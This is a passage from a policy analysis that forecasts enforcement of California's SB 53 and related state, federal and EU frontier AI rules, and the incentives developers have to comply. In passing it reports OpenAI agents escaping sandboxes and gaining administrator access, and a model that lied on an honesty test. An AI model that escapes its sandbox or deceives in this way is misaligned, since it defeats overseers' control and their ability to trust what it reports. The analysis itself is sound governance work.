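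The estimate is higher for the second year mainly because the office's staff will have read the developers' frameworks by then. New York's shorter reporting deadline also makes companies more likely to be late, and a missed 72-hour deadline is much easier to prove than a broken safety promise. A private settlement would not count. A ruling or settlement under SB 53 would raise the estimate, since New York's lawyers could copy California's complaint.

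### A challenge in court

The question is whether anyone will ask a judge to hold any part of the California, New York or Illinois law unconstitutional or overridden by federal law. This includes a company making either argument in its defence after a state sues it.

Adding another 20 unchallenged laws to the sample, to correct for its bias towards famous laws, lowers the share that drew a challenge to 35%. The three frontier laws should count as little more than one law for this purpose, because a company's arguments against one would mostly apply to the others.

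So far the industry has shown little interest in challenging these laws in court. SB 53 took effect without a suit, and companies planning to attack a whole law have usually sued by then. The states also chose rules that developers could accept. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that the laws which passed were modest ones that "mirror industrial practice". A developer that sued would therefore be publicly attacking rules much like its own published policy. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast.

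xAI is the likeliest exception, having sued over three other state AI laws. Illinois may be the likeliest target, because according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) its law is the only one of the three that requires audits by a third party. The Justice Department could also sue, though it has so far only joined cases that xAI started.

The Ninth Circuit's pending decision on AB 2013, California's training data law, will probably change the estimated chance of a suit against a frontier law more than anything else. That chance rises to about 50% if the judges block AB 2013 as compelled speech and falls to about 20% if they uphold it.

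Challenged speech laws have lost about 60% of the time. If someone sues over the frontier laws, 40% is a better estimate of the chance that a trial judge blocks at least one provision, because judges have twice refused xAI's requests to block laws aimed at AI developers. The provision most likely to be blocked is the duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which resemble the opinions that the Ninth Circuit would not let California demand in its design code. Incident reports should be safer because they are mostly factual and go to the state privately.

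### A fine from Brussels

The European Commission's power to fine model providers began 29 months before the end of 2028. Its first fines under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act took 13 and 27 months, so both came in less time than that. With two successes in two trials, the rule of succession gives a 75% chance of a first fine by the end of 2028, but two cases are a weak basis for an estimate.

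Whether the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic before the deadline would depend partly on how quickly it handles the case. If it opened formal proceedings in January 2027 and took 13 months, as it did with Apple and Meta, it would issue a fine in February 2028. If it took two years, as it did with X, the fine would come in January 2029, a few weeks after the deadline. The AI Office's small staff, the dispute over models that escape during testing, and American pressure could all slow the case. The Commission could also end it without a fine by accepting binding promises, as it did with TikTok.

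Formal proceedings are slightly more likely than not to open by the end of March 2027. If they do, the chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is about 60%. If none have opened by the end of 2027, that chance is about 10%.

### Wider or narrower

Legislators, voters or regulators changed three laws in the sample after they took effect, and all three became broader. That record gives an 80% chance that the next change to SB 53 would widen it. The estimate here is nearer 90%, because the July attack exposed a specific gap in the reporting rules and OpenAI itself has asked the state to close it.

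It is less certain whether the legislature will act by the end of 2027. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced on 7 December, that would temporarily ban work on self-improving AI, create safety standards and require plans for emergency shutdowns. If lawmakers passed these as separate statutes, SB 53 would stay the same, so the question would resolve as "not amended" even though California's rules had become much stricter.

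Governor Newsom has preferred to act in other ways. In September he told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Twelve days after that order, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) featured laws that dealt mostly with workplaces, health care, deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, along with safety checks on companies that make synthetic genes. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide on next year's bills, probably in September or October. An early statement from that governor would raise or lower the estimate a lot.

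### The words most likely to be fought over

Courts may take years to settle the meaning of any of SB 53's terms, as they did with the hacking and biometric privacy laws. There is perhaps a 15% chance that an appeals court will publish a ruling on SB 53 by the end of 2029. A trial judge could interpret the law sooner. Three phrases look the most open to dispute.

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a framework has to cover. Besides thresholds for casualties and damage, it requires a "foreseeable and material risk" and harm "arising from a single incident". The state could use some of its existing evidence to argue that a risk meets this definition. In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and describes agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. A company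 would reply that foreseeing a break-in is very different from foreseeing a catastrophe.

The state might also try to add together the more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents. This would probably fail, because the statute requires a single incident. In *Cothron*, judges applied the plain words of Illinois's biometric law even though the result was extreme, and here the plain words favour the company. However, the state can prove that a company ignored a risk it had promised to manage in its framework without showing that a disaster happened.

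The second phrase is "materially false or misleading statement." SB 53 bans such statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Judges will probably borrow from securities law, where a false statement is material if a reasonable investor would have considered it important. SB 53 does not specify whose judgement replaces the investor's. It might be a customer's or a state official's, and an official would care about technical details that few customers would notice.

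Securities law also protects vague praise and honest opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. "We believe this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe" would be an opinion, while "We monitor every test" would be a statement of fact. The complaint against OpenAI relies on assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, some of which are specific enough to be proved false. There is about an 80% chance that a court would read the phrase narrowly, excluding general assurances and small mistakes. Two appeals courts read "falsity or deception" in the federal spam law similarly.

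The hardest phrase in SB 53 is "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company will say that its framework describes goals. It can cite the Ninth Circuit's 2017 ruling that Hewlett-Packard had not misled investors when its chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". But that case was about whether the code was a false statement, while SB 53 makes compliance a legal duty. The precedent would therefore help a company much more with a sentence such as "we aim to test thoroughly" than with a promise to place every model in a risk tier.

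A company could also argue that private documents should not serve as law. The judge in *United States v. Drew* refused to let a website's terms of use define a crime, partly because users could not be expected to know them. AI developers can hardly make that argument, because they write their own frameworks. Courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a framework the same way. But the law imposes a penalty, and courts have traditionally read such laws narrowly. A judge would most likely (about 70%) enforce specific commitments as written but not general aims.

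### Five federal proposals

Congress could make most of these questions irrelevant by overriding the state laws. Its proposals have moved steadily away from doing so.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Override of state law | Main federal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Yes, for laws on developing AI models | Outside verification of developers; a larger federal AI testing centre |
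| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | Yes, for new duties on catastrophic risk | Emergency orders; up to $10 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Summary published | None for stronger state laws | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None for stronger state laws | Safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies |
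| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | None for stronger state laws | Approval before release |

The June draft would have suspended enforcement of the state frontier laws while it was in force. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". DLA Piper notes that the draft defined development as whatever a developer does before deployment. A state might therefore have argued that it could still require incident reports after a model's release, but the FAQ shows that the sponsors meant to displace these laws. The draft would also have raised the authorised budget of the federal testing centre, CAISI, from $15 million to $100 million a year.

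The draft was much narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, still asked Congress to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The July bill was narrower. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said it left alone state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Bonta's current suit against OpenAI might therefore have survived the bill. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk. The word "new" could mean that SB 53 would have stayed in force but California could no longer have expanded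 it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the ban would apply at once and never expire, while the private market for checking companies' safety work would take years to build. ARI also feared that courts might apply the ban to laws protecting patients and consumers.

None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for her own state, Utah.

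Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws by the end of 2027 because each side can block the other. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, and the current Democratic bills leave state laws in place. President Trump wants to displace state laws and can veto bills that don't. Congress has also been slow on AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The most likely path to an override is a trade in which Democrats accept one in return for strong federal standards, as Trahan was willing to do in June and July. If the administration tried to override state laws without Congress, the dispute would end up in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every such move since December 2025, according to Broadband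 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress has about a 15% chance of passing any frontier AI law by the end of 2027. Even if it passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, the state laws would still be on their own for a long time, because most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, around the end of 2028. But its emergency powers to halt a dangerous model would apply almost immediately.

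A federal law that doesn't override state laws could still change how states enforce them. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, and a company that chose that option and then broke the federal rule would violate SB 53. The first SB 53 case could therefore depend on whether the company met a federal standard. But a strong federal regulator would also give Bonta a reason to leave frontier models to Washington, so if any of the three current bills passed, the estimated chance of a first SB 53 case by the end of 2028 would fall from 45% to about 35%.

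## What the forecasts imply for AI developers' compliance

On the estimates above, SB 53 has a 25% chance of producing its first case by the end of 2027 and a 45% chance by the end of 2028. Developers have to decide now how strictly to follow it. The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard model of such decisions in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*, which assumed that offenders weigh their gains against the likely punishment. A company that reasons this way obeys a rule when

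C < p × F

Here C is the cost of complying, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the company will have to pay it.

A rare heavy fine deters as much as a frequent light one if p × F, the probability of a fine times its size, is the same. Catching more offenders costs the state money, while raising a fine costs it almost nothing, which suggests that a small enforcement office should rely on large fines. California instead limited enforcement of SB 53 to one office and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

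### Ten minutes of revenue

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for one violation equals ten and a half minutes of revenue. The company might also avoid the fine, which weakens the threat further. The 25% estimate is the chance of a case against any developer, and the state could lose that case. Even a company that expected to be the defendant in any such case, and to lose, would expect to pay, on average, no more than $250,000 for a violation by the end of 2027.

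Suppose the company had to delay a new model to keep a promise in its framework, and the delay cost 1% of one week's revenue, or about $9.6 million. The expected fine would match that cost only after about 38 separate violations. If the fine were certain, ten violations would be enough, or one under the original $10 million cap.

Real precautions can be expensive and can slow research. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company also paused some internal work on its Astra model until better controls were ready. The threat of SB 53 fines can't explain that decision.

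### Costs that the fine leaves out

The formula can account for those reasons if F includes everything a company might lose. For a large developer, most of those potential losses come from outside SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds its duties to those in other laws and leaves existing remedies available. A developer could fully follow its own framework and still face a suit like California's against OpenAI, which relies on older, general laws.

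An injunction could cost far more than a fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $625 million if a court order delayed its new models and reduced its revenue by 5% for three months. A 1 in 625 chance of such an order has the same expected cost as a $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed.

A lawsuit also forces a company to hand over internal documents, which can support further claims by other states, customers or investors. This gives a developer with embarrassing records a reason to settle early, and it's a reason for any developer that expects to be sued to keep better records.

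Publicity can hurt a company before any court rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Government agencies and large businesses also vet their suppliers, and a developer with a proven violation could lose a contract worth many times the fine. Nobody can measure these effects for SB 53 yet because no court has found a violation.

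Most of these consequences follow from accidents that become public. A company that quietly skips a risk assessment and has no accident will probably avoid them. General law and reputation therefore give developers strong reasons to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but much weaker reasons to do everything they promise in their frameworks.

### When nobody knows the standard

Becker's formula assumes that the company knows what the law requires. Richard Craswell and John Calfee dropped that assumption in a 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, and found that uncertainty can lead companies to do either more or less than the law requires. Extra care reduces the chance of breaking an unclear rule, which encourages companies to do more. But a careless company may escape punishment if the judge is lenient, and a careful one may still lose, which encourages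 them to do less.

A simple example shows when each effect is larger. Suppose each week of safety testing costs $2 million, and a company that tests for less time than a judge later requires loses an average of $15 million, counting the cases where nobody sues.

| What the company thinks a judge will require | Cheapest choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 weeks | 4 weeks | $8 million |
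| 4 weeks (50% likely), or 3 or 5 (25% each) | 5 weeks | $10 million |
| Anything from 0 to 8 weeks, all equally likely | No testing | $13.3 million |

The average requirement is four weeks in every row. When the company is slightly unsure, a fifth week of testing is well worth its cost. When it has almost no idea, each extra week costs $2 million but removes only a ninth of the risk, which is worth about $1.7 million. If the expected loss were $1 million instead of $15 million, the company would do no testing in any of the three cases.

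Companies are therefore most likely to do more than the law requires where extra caution is easy, as when platforms delete pictures under the Take It Down Act. Under SB 53, the closest equivalent is incident reporting, since a developer that is unsure whether an event counts can easily report it confidentially. But the Attorney General may also see the report, so a company that fears a lawsuit has some reason not to file one.

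Testing and monitoring are expensive, and nobody knows how much of either a judge would decide that a promise such as "we test our models thoroughly" requires. The third row is the better guide in this case, and developers will probably do less testing and monitoring than a strict judge would want. Court rulings would reduce the uncertainty, but an appeal ruling on SB 53 is unlikely before 2030.

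### Companies that write their own rules

Under SB 53, a developer that finds a promise too expensive to keep can promise less instead of breaking it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain. The statute lists ten subjects and requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each. The Assembly committee summarized this as a duty to explain "whether and how" developers manage catastrophic risk. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it uses them when it thinks they would help, a promise that almost nothing it did later could break.

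SB 53 limits this in two ways. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot weaken the document in secret. The ban on misleading statements also covers what the developer says about following the framework. Neither rule stops a developer from writing a weak framework in the first place.

In November 2025 the main American developers each had one safety policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a separate document for legal purposes.

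| Date | Company | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI | Dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards; replaced "would" with "may" in several places | Before SB 53 was law |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Made its danger thresholds less precise; allowed comparison with competitors' risks to justify a release | A week before Governor Newsom signed |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic | Published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework | Just before the law took effect |
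| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards fell short | 54 days after the law took effect |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Published a separate Frontier Governance Framework | Five months after the law took effect |

The first two changes, which Stelling and colleagues documented, suggest that companies would have loosened their policies without SB 53. Google DeepMind could have been anticipating the law, since the bill was nearly finished by then, but competition is at least as likely an explanation.

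The two separate frameworks are more clearly a response to regulation. Anthropic said its new document would be used to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a practical reason for the split, which is that the company wanted to keep the policy focused on its central safety measures. But the split also means that California cannot enforce the promises in the voluntary policy under SB 53's framework clause.

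Anthropic had also argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, the company dropped its own pause commitment. It explained its reasons at length, so the change wasn't quiet, but SB 53 did nothing to prevent it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July.

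Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's legal framework is much thinner than its voluntary one because the legal one defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and Anthropic describes the legal framework as explaining its approach to safeguards. Still, a company with both kinds of framework has good reason to put its most demanding promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them carries no fine.

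There is a serious case for promising less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments that a company won't keep. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that must stop work if a model fails a test has a strong reason to find that the model passed. Heavier fines for breaking a framework would increase that pressure and could make the published test results less reliable.

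### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework on 28 May to accompany the Preparedness Framework it had used for years. The company still calls the older document the foundation of its approach, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that, for California's SB 53, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". That statement would probably be almost enough for a court to decide which document the law makes binding.

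OpenAI would have a better defence in the document's wording, which is firm on procedure and loose on most of the substance.

| Subject | What the document commits OpenAI to | How easily the state could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Using them "where appropriate and practicable" | Hard, since OpenAI can argue that a tier was impracticable |
| Harmful manipulation | An "exploratory" approach with no tiers described | Very hard |
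| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Hard |
| Outside experts | It "may solicit" their input | Almost impossible |
| Unacceptable risk | No release without further safeguards | Possible, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| Changes to the framework | Publishing material updates, with reasons, within 30 days | Easy |

One sentence in the framework is unusually concrete: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." In other words, models run in isolated environments with limited access to outside networks. Two months later, OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment. But the sentence is in a passage about insider threats, and the framework's risk assessments apply mainly to models that OpenAI has already released, so lawyers could argue at length about whether it covers a model under test.

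The legal document is weaker in some respects, but it covers loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI also uses it as a public summary of the more detailed framework that the EU's code of practice requires. The code asks signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, so they cannot lower their promises as freely in Europe as in California.

### Scores for promises, but not for keeping them

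Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made much stronger promises.

The low scores matter for enforcement because many reflect vague language. Every company scored below 25% on defining its acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could check. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualified the most important actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that it was difficult to tell from the frameworks whether a company had kept its commitments.

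Their scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a modest framework may be careful in practice. Nobody appears to have published comparable scores for how closely companies follow their frameworks. The nearest thing is the Midas Project's list of suspected breaches. Because a critic chose the entries, the list can show that companies broke some promises, but not how many they kept.

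Two of Gallagher's cases show why precise promises are easier to police. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model built for coding, but anyone could see that 71.9% was over the limit. Google, by contrast, had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said at first that its earlier evaluations still applied, and later that it had done additional ones, but outsiders could not check either statement.

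The Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders. SB 53 gives the company little reason to do this, because a measurable threshold would make a fine likely.

### Why OpenAI asked for a tougher law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training and stronger security throughout development, which suggests that developers do not only want to minimise their legal duties. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek such changes.

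The Hugging Face attack was only one reason. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a plan on 2 June, weeks before the attack, for federal rules that would codify SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. A single national standard based on rules it already followed would have suited the company.

Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that OpenAI can absorb the cost of strict rules more easily than its competitors. In Becker's terms, a company that has already decided to pay C gains when the law makes its rivals pay it too. But this probably explains only part of the request, because most of SB 53's duties would not apply to small start-ups, and the rivals OpenAI fears most can afford to comply.

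The request also carried little financial risk, because OpenAI could easily afford the existing fines, and the reported proposals for wider duties did not include higher fines or a right for private parties to sue. The request is good evidence that OpenAI expects to monitor its models in training anyway, but weaker evidence of whether it would comply with a rule it disliked.

### Outside checks

Companies have also given outsiders access without any law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

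These arrangements raise p, because an evaluator who sees a company ignore its framework can publish that, and the Attorney General can read it. This makes them evidence against the view that companies will do only what fines force them to. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and will be most tempted to do so when the evaluators have found something serious.

In 2026 California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a framework for AI auditing that includes independent verification organisations. WilmerHale notes that Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws, and expects outside assessments to become more important for compliance. California's new laws could give the state a supply of recognised auditors, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire one, because legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

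Gallagher also argues that an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its legal framework would probably find that it had, because the company wrote the framework to be easy to follow. Gallagher would rather copy financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the board. That would remove the incentive to promise little, but someone would have to write good standards for a technology that changes every few months. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended SB 53 for not attempting to do so.

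Audits would be more useful for catching a company that claims to have done something it hasn't. An auditor can check whether a test took place or whether monitoring was switched on, even if the framework is vague about what should happen next.

### Employees as informants

Most of the facts that would prove a violation are inside the company, so its staff may be the state's best source. Their effect on deterrence is easiest to see if p is split into three parts:

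p = d × s × w

Here d is the chance that the state learns of a violation, s the chance that it then sues, and w the chance that it wins. If d is 10%, s is 50% and w is 70%, then p is 3.5%, and the expected fine for a hidden violation is at most $35,000. If good protection for whistleblowers raised d to 40%, the expected fine would rise to at most $140,000, which is still trivial for a large developer. The greater threat is that a whistleblower's information could also support a suit under general law.

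SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated the employee the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter.

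These protections are strong but cover a small group. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may fall outside that definition, and legislators removed contractors from it. The list of protected disclosures does not include telling a journalist.

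California's general whistleblower law narrows the gap by protecting other employees who report a violation of SB 53 to the government. But they lack the special protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. That could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, which state officials thought the company had no duty to report.

A vague framework also weakens whistleblower protection. An employee who sees a company ignore an "exploratory" approach may have no specific broken promise to point to, such as a skipped test, and therefore no reasonable cause to believe that anyone has violated anything.

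SB 53 also offers informants no reward. Under federal securities law, informants receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same scheme would pay nothing for a single SB 53 violation, because the maximum fine is exactly $1 million. An employee who reports a developer risks a well-paid career with no financial reward, so the state will probably hear mainly from people who are alarmed about safety or have already left the company.

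From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. A substantial number in the first report would be a reason to raise the estimated chance of an SB 53 case. A very low number would be harder to interpret, as New York City found with its hiring law, because employees may have seen nothing wrong or may have decided not to risk speaking up.
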